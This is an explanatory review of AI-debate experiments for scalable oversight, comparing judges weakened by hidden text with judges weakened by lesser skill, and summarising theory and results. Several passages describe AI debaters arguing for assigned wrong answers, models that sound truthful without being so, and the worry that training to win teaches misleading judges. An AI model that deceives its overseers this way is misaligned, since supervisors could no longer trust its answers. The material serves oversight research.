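# Information gaps and capability gaps: what makes the judge weak in AI oversight experiments

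## How oversight experiments make a judge weak

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task. Developers commonly have people score or compare a language model's answers, then train the model to give more of the kind they preferred. This method depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. When raters cannot, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), training produces a model that sounds truthful but may not be.

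Debate is one proposed remedy. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who then decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. In the paper's example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point and didn't need to, because each system had a reason to raise whatever hurt the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

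### Questions with known answers

If neither the judge nor the experimenter can tell whether an answer is right, nobody can tell whether the debate helped. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers, usually from an existing multiple-choice test, and keep the answers from the judge. The judge stands in for a future human supervisor, who would have no answer key. The experimenter uses the key only to mark the judge's work.

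This arrangement comes from an idea called sandwiching. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then finding ways for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of her examples, people who cannot program try to train a coding model as well as expert software engineers could. In another, people who know very little about economics or physics do the same for a model that answers long questions in those fields. She also suggested an English and French translation model, trained by people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other.

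Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) set out the rules in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts may use the model however they like, but they get no help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts only judge how well the non-experts did at the end. Bowman and colleagues then ran a simplified version in which a published answer key replaced the experts and the participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it.

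The experimenters gave participants two kinds of question, each with four answers to choose from. MMLU is a collection of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Working alone, they averaged 57% on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY. The model's best scores were 66% and 67%. Participants who could question the model reached 75% and 77%, well short of the published estimates for experts, 90% and 93.5%.

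Such an experiment depends on participants who do worse than the model on their own. In each group of five, one person outperformed the model unaided (84% on MMLU, 89% on the timed reading test), so Bowman and colleagues dropped both people from the results. They acknowledged that this selection made it harder to see cases in which the model's help fails. They also told participants the right answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, but a real supervisor of a superhuman system would never get that feedback.

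Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later simplified the setup further in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They kept the answer key but replaced the non-expert humans with language models, which cost less and allow far more trials. In much of this literature, "the judge" is therefore a language model that stands in for a person.

### One question, two procedures

This invented example follows the rules in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). In a science-fiction story, a pilot abandons a space station. The question is why she leaves, and the two possible answers are that the air supply is failing, which is correct, and that headquarters has ordered her home. Two debaters, both copies of the same language model, have the whole story, while the judge has the question and the two answers but not the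 story.

The experimenter assigns one debater the air supply and the other the order from headquarters. Assigning sides ensures that one debater always argues for the wrong answer, whereas in the original game of Irving and colleagues the debaters chose their own answers and could agree. In the first round, both write up to 150 words without seeing each other's text. The debater for the air supply quotes a line in which the pilot taps a falling gauge, and its opponent quotes a radio message telling her to return. A program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, and the experimenter tells the judge to trust only verified quotations. In the second round, each debater has read the other's opening, and the debater for the air supply quotes a passage showing that the pilot had packed before the message came. In the third round, each debater gives a last reply. After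 the third round, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

A consultancy on the same question has one AI system, the consultant, and the experimenter assigns it an answer. Suppose it gets the order from headquarters. It quotes the radio message, truthfully, and leaves out the packing. Nobody else in the conversation has read the story, so the order of events comes to light only if the judge thinks to ask about it and the consultant gives a straight reply. The judge can put questions between rounds and decides after the third. A consultant may write 300 words per round, which gives the judge the same total of 900 words as a debate. The experimenter then runs a second consultancy in which the consultant defends the air supply. Across the whole experiment the consultant is therefore wrong exactly half the time. (In a variant, open consultancy, it argues for the answer it prefers.)

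Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. They meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a single expert argues without an opponent and the listener cannot check the expert's claims. Consultants argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, which also gives the judge the same starting odds as in debate.

Michael and colleagues' own version, with human debaters and human judges, let the judge decide when to stop. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and then either ended the session or continued. The score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who has put 80% on the correct answer must reach about 83% to make up for the penalty of one more round. They penalized extra rounds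 to keep the judge weak. Each debater could quote only 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story, but with unlimited rounds the debaters could have shown the judge all of it.

### Scoring the judge

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. For consultancy, the experimenter averages the judge's accuracy across runs with a correct consultant and runs with an incorrect one. A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%, the same as random guessing.

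A judge's accuracy means little without baselines for comparison. In the direct-answering baseline, which Khan and colleagues call the naive judge, the judge answers without help from any stronger system. With two possible answers and a hidden story, accuracy should be near 50%, though it will be higher if the judge knows the story or can guess from the wording of the answers. Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories to limit such guessing, and in 91% of their debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. In the full-text baseline, the same judge answers alone but can read the story. This gives a reasonable upper limit for what debate could achieve with that judge.

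Some recent experiments add intermediate conditions. In one condition of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees only the stronger model's answer. In another, the judge also sees a critic's opening verdict on that answer, but no further argument. Comparing these conditions with a full debate shows how much the arguments help beyond seeing a stronger model's answer or verdict.

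Khan and colleagues also report the performance gap recovered, a measure they take from earlier work by Burns and colleagues on training strong models with weak supervision:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − direct answering) / (best baseline − direct answering)

Every term on the right is a judge accuracy, and "protocol" means the method being tested, such as debate or consultancy. Suppose the judge scores 50% by direct answering, 90% with the full text and 80% after a debate. Debate has then recovered (80 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 75%, of the gap. If the judge scored 60% after consultancy, consultancy would have recovered 25%.

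The ratio can make a small improvement look large when the gap is small. If direct answering reaches 86% and the full text 90%, a debate that adds two points recovers half the gap. The ratio is negative if a protocol leaves the judge less accurate than direct answering. If the judge sees the whole problem from the start, the full-text baseline is the same as direct answering, so the denominator is zero and the experimenter needs another ceiling, such as the accuracy of the stronger model answering alone.

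### Why experimenters have to make the weakness

The theory behind debate concerned a judge who has the whole question but too little computing power to answer it. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some enormous number. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent picks out a half with a false count, the first debater divides it the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left, which takes about forty steps for a range of a trillion. The judge only has to do a little addition along the way and test whether that last number is prime.

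Testing this on people would have needed AI systems that reason better than people do, and in 2018 there were hardly any outside a few games. Irving and colleagues wrote that existing systems were mostly weaker than humans, so they proposed using debaters who know more than the judge instead of debaters who reason better. In their one completed experiment, two game-playing programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and each claimed a different digit. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. For human players, they proposed a game in which the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater can reveal one pixel. Michael and colleagues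 and Khan and colleagues used the same design with stories hidden from the judge, and their debaters revealed quotations instead of pixels. A reader replying to Cotra's post suggested a similar approach for sandwiching, in which people who could do the task are given too little time or denied some of the relevant facts.

The other way to make a judge weak is to choose a less able one and show it the same material as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues did this with questions in mathematics, logic and science. They had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debate and used weaker models as judges, down to the small Gemma 7B. They considered a judge that lacks only the text to be artificially limited, and wanted to test gaps in skill as well.

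Experimenters still weaken their judges on purpose, even though AI systems have improved enormously since 2018. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) kept the same advising models and varied the model that judged them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses a model judge's verdicts as the training signal, weakened that judge to test whether extra rounds of debate would then matter more. Stronger debaters don't remove the need for a weakened judge, because the experimenter still has to check whether the judge's verdicts are correct. Cotra anticipated that once a model is better than every human at a task without a clear measure of success, there would be nothing left to check it against. Experiments therefore need debaters who are stronger than the judge and answers that the experimenter can check, and the easiest way to get both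 is to weaken the judge.

Hiding a text from the judge and choosing a less able judge can both lower the score for direct answering to the same level, but the two judges may need quite different help. A judge who has not read the story can use a decisive passage as soon as a debater quotes it. When the judge has the whole mathematical problem but cannot follow it, a debater has no new facts to quote, so the judge has to assess the reasoning. The question for the rest of this report is whether results obtained with an information gap (the judge lacks material) carry over to a capability gap (the judge has the material but less skill in using it), and which of these gaps people will face when they supervise systems that surpass them.

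## What separates an information gap from a capability gap

A judge may reach a wrong verdict because it lacked a fact, or because it had every fact and reasoned badly. To tell which, researchers can give the judge everything the debaters can see, with enough time to read it, and ask it to answer alone. If its accuracy rises to the level the debaters reach on their own, the judge had an information gap. Any shortfall that remains is a capability gap.

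Suppose a judge scores 50% without a story and 80% with it, while the debaters, answering alone, score 95%. The story raises this judge's score by 30 points, and the debaters' greater skill accounts for the other 15. These amounts depend on which gap the experimenter closes first. A judge with the debaters' skill but no story would still score about 50%, so closing the skill gap first would add almost nothing, and the story would then add all 45 points. The test closes the information gap first because an experimenter can give a judge material but not skill.

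### One question, three judges

Suppose two factories make the same chemical, and the question is which had the higher average yield last week. The records give each day's yield as a percentage.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North factory | 91 | 92 | 90 | 93 | 54 |
| South factory | 86 | 85 | 87 | 86 | 86 |

The north factory averages 84 and the south factory 86, so the south factory is the correct answer. One debater argues for each.

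A judge who can compute averages but cannot see the table faces an information gap, because it would answer correctly on its own if it had the table. The debater for the north factory quotes the figures for Monday to Thursday, and its opponent quotes Friday's. Once a program has confirmed the quotations, the judge has all ten numbers and computes the averages.

There is a capability gap if the judge can see the table but cannot compute averages. This judge counts days, sees that the north factory was ahead on four out of five, and chooses it. The debater for the south factory has no new figure to offer and must turn the average into steps that the judge can follow. The north factory was ahead by a total of 22 points on four days (5, 7, 3 and 7) and behind by 32 on Friday. A judge who can add will accept that much. But the judge must also accept that an average depends on the size of the leads,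 rather than the number of days. The other debater will deny this, and quoting the table won't settle the dispute.

Finally, a competent judge might have only two minutes with a table of 10,000 rows. By the test, this is an information gap, because the judge would match the debaters if it had time to work through the rows. But quotations help much less than they did with the five-day table, because a few rows can't establish an average over 10,000. Irving and colleagues suggest the same method here as for counting primes, in which the debaters keep dividing the set until they reach a single entry. This takes about 14 steps for 10,000 rows, and the judge must also understand how the debaters mark off each subset. So although the judge lacks only time, it needs somebody to break the calculation into pieces, just as a judge with a capability gap does.

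### Cases that strain the test

In this test, "enough time to read it" has to mean time to read but not time to learn, because with ten free years many people could learn the mathematics they now lack, and most capability gaps would disappear. By that rule, the participants in Bowman and colleagues' timed reading test had an information gap. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) instead model a person's chance of carrying out a check correctly as depending on the effort spent, the mental load of the check and the person's expertise, while fatigue limits the number of checks. In their model, a rushed expert and an unhurried novice can make equally many mistakes. Only extra time shows the difference, because the expert will improve and the novice mostly won't.

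Language models also know things that appear in no document in the experiment. Khan and colleagues call this "parametric knowledge", which a model absorbs in training and a debater can't easily cite or prove. The experimenter can't give the judge the debaters' parameters, but could give it the relevant fact in writing. If the judge then answers correctly, it had an information gap. A debater who states the same fact helps the judge less, because the judge can't tell whether the debater made it up. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which two debaters can't usefully argue about if the judge never sees the coin.

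Kenton and colleagues instead count factual knowledge as a capability, along with mathematical reasoning and creativity, and describe question sets without a hidden text as free of information asymmetry. One of these sets is GPQA, a collection of very difficult science questions. They also ran a version of GPQA in which only the debaters could read an article explaining the answer. A fact the judge lacks is therefore a capability gap in the first version and an information gap in the second. For supervision, it may be more useful to ask whether the judge can verify the fact once a debater has stated it.

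Expertise mixes facts with trained skill. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to judge debates on ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aviation or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably choose the wrong answer, and one sentence from a reliable source would correct that belief. By the test, this is an information gap, although Carro and colleagues describe their design as a capability asymmetry.

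Irving and colleagues give an example of the opposite kind, a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Even with every page and a glossary, the judge might still be unable to follow it. They suggest that the debaters could narrow the dispute to one logical step, such as whether a conclusion follows from three statements that both sides accept. A person could check that step without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this kind of checking, and left open whether real people could do it reliably.

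If only the debaters have a calculator or can run code, the experimenter could give the judge the tool's output or the tool itself. For example, if only the debaters can run programs on the 10,000-row table, the judge could still use the computed averages immediately, provided that something guarantees they are genuine. Withholding those averages therefore creates an information gap. Access to the tool helps only a judge who can write the program, and a judge who can't has a capability gap. Khan and colleagues thought that debates about mathematics might need simulators to serve the purpose that verified quotations serve in debates about stories. Carro and colleagues avoid classifying one-sided tool access as either gap by listing it as a separate way to create an asymmetry.

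Private reasoning is the hardest case to classify. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters write out their thinking before they argue, and the judge sees only the argument. Taken literally, the test requires the experimenter to give the judge this thinking too. The judge's accuracy might then rise sharply, if only because the notes could reveal which answer the debater really believes. But when the judge has the whole mathematical problem, the notes contain nothing that a sufficiently skilled judge couldn't work out. The sensible rule is to give the judge the material the debaters started with but not their reasoning about it, which places private reasoning under the capability gap. The same rule divides what Zhang and colleagues call an AI system's private state, which includes its weights and any documents it has retrieved. The judge should get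 the documents, because they are starting material. The weights are mostly skill, but they also store facts, so the problem of parametric knowledge remains.

### Why a gap depends on the judge and the task

A dataset has no gap of its own. The same hidden story can produce one gap or two, depending on who judges.

| | Judge is the same model as the debaters | Judge is a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
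| Debaters alone see the text | Information gap | Both gaps |
| Everyone sees everything | Neither gap | Capability gap |

In one of Khan and colleagues' conditions, GPT-4-Turbo both argued and judged, so the gap was almost purely informational. The debaters still had a small extra advantage, because each of their arguments was the most persuasive of 16 drafts. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged instead, there was also a capability gap. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, had Gemini Pro 1.5 judge copies of itself on questions that the judge and debaters could both see in full. They concluded that they could learn little about scalable oversight from this condition, because the judge had no weakness to overcome.

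Whether either gap exists depends on the task as much as on the choice of models. Hiding a text from the judge creates no information gap if the judge can answer without it. Kenton and colleagues say this may be true of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with short articles. A weaker model may match a stronger one when a single sentence in the text gives the answer, but fall behind when it has to infer the answer from several scenes.

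For this reason, general rankings are a poor guide to the gap in a particular experiment. Carro and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater because it outperformed their model judges on public benchmarks, though they acknowledge the limits of that measure. When not prompted to hold a particular belief, two of those judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the true statement about 85% of the time before any debate. Debate could therefore correct at most the remaining 15% of their answers, regardless of the difference in benchmark scores.

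### How debate theory limits the judge

The theorems about debate also need a weak judge, and they define its weakness precisely. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm that reads the question and the debate and returns a verdict. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without help, the judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one AI system proposes a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check. If a second system may reply, the judge can settle whether some proposal survives every possible objection. Each further exchange lets it settle questions with another level of proposal and objection.

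When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One such problem is determining who wins from a given position in Go when the number of moves is limited. The debaters play out the game, and the judge checks that they follow the rules and counts the score.

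The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge sees the entire question and makes no mistakes. The judge therefore has a capability gap but no information gap. The assumption about the debaters is demanding, because an honest debater may need an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that requirement. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper treats human judgment as an oracle, a source that gives yes-or-no answers without showing how it reaches them. The debaters use their training to predict what people would answer, but the judge has to ask actual people, so the theorems count the judge's questions. In the simplest protocol,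 one debater writes out every step of a long task, the other points to one step as mistaken, and the judge checks only that step. The number of questions put to people therefore stays constant however long the task is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate a version of debate for uncertain judgments with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A debater excludes one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of people would agree. When its opponent challenges the exclusion, human raters examine only that study, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. Small errors in these estimates could add up over thousands of steps, so the theorem holds only if slight changes in people's judgments don't change the final answer much. It also applies only to work that a person could verify by reading all of it. This judge can handle each step but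 not the total, so it is more like the judge with 10,000 rows and two minutes than the one who cannot compute averages.

Later theory mostly keeps this judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) again treats people as an oracle that the protocol should consult rarely, and addresses dishonest arguments whose flaws an opponent cannot find. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show that the amount of checking needed depends on the claim. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and a debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly counted as support, so an opponent who picks one of the alleged supporters at random finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If the debater says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single error reverses the result, and the opponent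 may have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, a debater who rests a claim on such a narrow margin loses. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better while it treats human judgment as a black box.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, limit how much the judge looks at. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read across the question and the debate to be sure of the right verdict. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of about a million logic gates, each turning two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't fit its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number (20 bits), then its claimed output and two inputs (three bits). The judge can therefore check the computation by reading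 23 bits, without carrying it out.

The judge can't succeed with far fewer inspections. If it chooses each bit based on the previous ones, *k* inspections can lead it to at most about 2ᵏ different places. An answer that depends on every bit of a million-bit question therefore needs about 20 inspections, because with fewer, some part of the question would be out of reach of every challenge. More generally, for every problem that debate can decide, the number of inspections needed grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. These results assume all-powerful debaters. One line of the definition withholds the question from the debaters, but they must be able to see it because the protocols require them to compute with it.

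The query theorem limits how much the judge can inspect, much as the story experiments limit quotations, but its judge can open any part of the question, and what it finds there is certain to be genuine. In a hidden-story experiment, the judge reads only the passages that the debaters choose. The theorem also needs an answer that follows from exact steps, so that any false answer contains at least one plainly wrong step. A question such as why a character leaves a space station doesn't meet this requirement, because a debater can quote accurately and still mislead. The theorems on limited computation are even less like the story experiments, since their judge has the whole question from the start. Irving and colleagues discuss questions too large to show to a person, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, and would let the debaters reveal small regions of it. That is the closest match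 to hiding a story, but their theorem covers a judge who has the whole question.

We also can't conclude much from these theorems about a judge who makes mistakes while checking. Zhang and colleagues allow for such mistakes in a simpler setting, in which one AI system defends a claim and a person checks parts of it. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but each check gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If each round has a 95% chance that the system answers adequately and the person checks correctly, a true claim has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds. Breaking a problem into small steps therefore helps with a capability gap only if the steps become easy enough to offset the added chances for error.

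### The missing upper baseline

With an information gap, the full-text baseline keeps the judge's skill fixed and changes only the judge's access to the text. If judges score lower with a debate than with the full text, the debate has failed to convey some of the text's useful information. Measuring this baseline takes little effort with language models but is slow with people. Khan and colleagues did not measure it with their human judges and relied instead on an earlier result, in which the reading test's annotators scored 89% with access to the stories. Because Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every untimed annotator answered correctly, they expected their own judges to do at least that well with the stories.

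A capability gap offers no such comparison, because a judge with more skill is a different judge. Experimenters use the stronger model's own accuracy instead. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer on 84% of the text questions without an article and on 71% of those with images. A judge who always accepted this model's preferred answer would get the same scores, so they show how accurate a judge would be by trusting the model completely, but they don't set a limit on what supervision can achieve.

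In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants who had a model's help scored higher on exam questions than the model did alone. The model outscored the unaided participants by 9 points, but its help raised their score by 18. They therefore recovered 200% of the gap if the ceiling is the model's score, but 55% if it is the published estimate for human experts. A weak judge could also exceed the full-text baseline, since a debater could explain a passage that the judge would have misread alone. That baseline is a firm ceiling only when the debaters have no skill that the judge lacks.

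## Experiments that hide the text from the judge

Most experiments on debate with an information gap use QuALITY, the reading test from which Bowman and colleagues took their questions about stories. It includes records of how people answered when they had time to read the story and when they didn't, so experimenters can pick questions that people get wrong when rushed but find clear after reading carefully.

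### From a reading test to a debate

QuALITY's question writers read a whole passage and wrote questions with four possible answers each. Some annotators then answered without a time limit, while others had 45 seconds with the passage. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every untimed annotator answered it correctly and found it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the timed annotators got it right. They used only science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their human judges were unlikely to have read.

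The experimenter keeps two of the four answers for the debate, the correct one and the best distractor, which is the wrong answer that unhurried annotators found most tempting. A weak distractor would make debate look better than it is, because language models often concede when they have to defend something plainly false, and the judge then picks the right answer without weighing any arguments. Khan and colleagues saw such concessions on several other question sets and attribute them to training that rewards honesty. A long story usually has enough passages that hint at the wrong answer for a debater to make a plausible case for it.

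The debate then runs as in the space-station example. Each debater is instructed to put tags around anything it quotes, to bring new quotations instead of repeating old ones, and to point out when its opponent offers none. The program that verifies quotations ignores punctuation and capitalization, and skips any quotation without tags. A verified label means only that the words occur in the story. The program will verify a quotation even if the speaker is lying or the next sentence reverses the meaning.

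Finally, the judge reads the labelled transcript and chooses an answer. Khan and colleagues asked each model judge to decide every debate twice, the second time with the debaters in reverse order, because the models tended to favour an answer based on where it appeared.

### Early debates with the story on the screen

The first two experiments on QuALITY found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, with three judging each question. Some saw only the passage, some saw the passage and both sides' quotations, and some saw the passage, the quotations and the arguments.

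Quotations made the judges more accurate, but adding arguments didn't improve accuracy further. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. On these, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. The quotations may have helped partly because clicking on one scrolled the passage to the right place. Of 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

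Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment, in which ten professional writers rebutted the existing arguments. Sixteen judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals, and could abstain if unsure. In a comparison condition, judges saw the passage and quotations without any arguments, and chose correctly 74.8% of the time at both points. Judges who read the arguments were correct 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% after. The experimenters then changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Judges abstained more, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

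Later papers are imprecise about how much these judges could see. Michael and colleagues say the judge had 90 seconds with the full passage in both experiments, and Kenton and colleagues list them alongside the hidden-text experiments without mentioning that the judges had the text. In the one-turn experiment, the judges had the whole passage for 90 seconds, then another 30 seconds to answer without it. In the two-turn experiment, they had the passage for up to five minutes per verdict. Only a pilot for the two-turn experiment withheld the passage at first, and its judges saw it before their final verdict.

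Neither main experiment hid the text. The judges had an information gap because nobody can read 5,000 words in 90 seconds, but they could search the passage for the answer. Judges without the arguments still had the passage and quotations chosen by writers for both sides, so the arguments had to improve on a strong baseline. A null result under those conditions is weak evidence of how arguments would affect a judge who otherwise had no information about the text.

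### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judges, who could read only what the debaters wrote and quoted but could ask questions between rounds. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges, and nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The experiment had no direct-answering condition, but nearly all judges started close to even odds, so an unaided judge would presumably have scored about 50%. After each debate, the experimenters asked the debaters whether the official answer was correct. Some questions were ambiguous or wrong, so the experimenters put the ceiling on accuracy at 92.5%.

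These conditions weren't perfectly matched. Data collection began in February 2023, but consultancy was added only in June, by which time the group of participants had changed. Michael and colleagues checked for this with partial controls. The judges were also overconfident at the top of the scale. When they put at least 95% on an answer after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Such errors lower the score sharply, since 95% on the wrong answer scores log₂(0.05), or about −4.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, only slightly better than the −1 they would get by giving each answer 50% and stopping at once.

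The experimenters also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its 87 debates and 80% of its 76 consultancies, not a detectable difference. GPT-4 used the story poorly. In each debate round, the two GPT-4 debaters together quoted an average of 127 characters of new text, compared with 362 for two humans. Of the text GPT-4 quoted, 35% had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

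Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why their debates helped when those of Parrish and colleagues hadn't. First, their debates could always go on for another round, so debaters had to expect a reply to every claim. Second, their judges could question the debaters. Third, their judges couldn't look at the story. The third reason looks strongest, because later experiments found little benefit from extra rounds or from questions by the judge. The choice of comparison also matters, since a consultancy in which the judge can't see the story is much easier to beat than a passage with good quotations.

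### Language models as debaters

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes debates in which language models both argued and judged. According to Khan and colleagues, these debates lasted a single turn, had no human judges, and were used mainly to train debaters by reinforcement learning, with a reward for convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues call the results promising, while *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) says that the training Radhakrishnan described did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy.

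Khan and colleagues got a clear benefit from model debaters without training them. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts. With its help, a model judge reached 76% accuracy, up from 48% when answering directly, and human judges reached 88%, up from 60%. The 21 human judges, chosen from 30 recruits for agreeing with one another and explaining themselves well, gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in debates and consultancies. In earlier trials with GPT-4 debaters, the team varied the instructions, the length of arguments and the method of choosing drafts. Human accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92% across those trials.

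People who answered directly, without the story, were right 60% of the time, slightly better than chance, while a model judge without the story did no better than chance. People evidently guessed some of the answers, perhaps from the wording or from knowing how such stories tend to go.

In a follow-up, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming repeated the comparison on a small budget with debaters not optimised for persuasiveness, and reports that debate still helped. In another follow-up, Kenton and colleagues hid an article from the judge and also found that debate did better than direct answering, though worse than letting the judge read the article.

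### How much of the gap debate closes

With the full text, the model judge in the experiments by Khan and colleagues scored 92.5%, against 75.6% after a debate. Taking 48% for direct answering, the performance gap recovered is

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5, or about 62%.

It is unclear which question set the 75.6% and 92.5% figures come from, because the passage that compares them refers to two, a small one shared with the human judges and a larger one of 400. But Khan and colleagues also calculated the measure on the 400 questions and got 60%, so debate closed about three fifths of this judge's gap on either calculation.

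We can't make a similar calculation for the human judges, because the 88% comes from 47 questions and the 60% from 24 different ones, and the only ceiling available is the 89% from QuALITY's own annotators. With that ceiling, debate would have recovered 28 of 29 points, or 97%. If the ceiling is nearer 100%, as the stricter choice of questions suggests, the share falls toward 70%. Debate helped people a great deal, and they got more out of the transcripts than the model judges did, but we don't know how close they came to the accuracy they would have had with the story.

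### More persuasive debaters

If debate is to supervise stronger systems, the judge's accuracy should rise, or at least not fall, as the debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models. They varied the debaters' skill without using the answer key. Some debaters wrote more drafts than others, and another model, which could not see the story, chose the most persuasive draft. Some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism.

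They rated the debaters on the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Each debater also got two separate ratings, one for debates in which it had the correct answer and one for debates in which it had the wrong answer. Having the correct answer was an advantage, and the advantage grew with the debater's overall rating. When copies of the same debater then argued against each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. This held for three different judge models. (More persuasive consultants had the opposite effect.)

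People also judged less accurately with weaker debaters. But their accuracy was very similar with two of these, rated 79 and −60, even though those two were further apart in rating than the better one was from the top debater, rated 141. The ratings came from model judges and evidently don't capture everything that persuades a person. The debaters' developers had also trained them to be honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold for debaters inclined to deceive.

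Arnesen and colleagues went further and trained a debater to win. They began with a small model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and taught it the format from existing debates. The model then wrote pairs of alternative speeches for the same side of the same debate, and the experimenters recorded how confident the judge ended up in that side after each. They converted the two confidences, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a target probability that the first speech is better:

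*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Here γ is a constant that sets how much a difference in confidence affects the target. With γ = 5, confidences of 90% and 50% give a target of 88%, while confidences of 55% and 50% give only 56%. The model therefore learns much more when the confidences are far apart than when they are nearly equal. After this training, the judge's accuracy on debates between copies of the model rose by four percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Like Khan and colleagues' selection of drafts, the training needed no answer key.

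Four points is modest, and the result came from one small model on one reading test. It still counters the worry that training a model to win would mainly teach it to mislead the judge.

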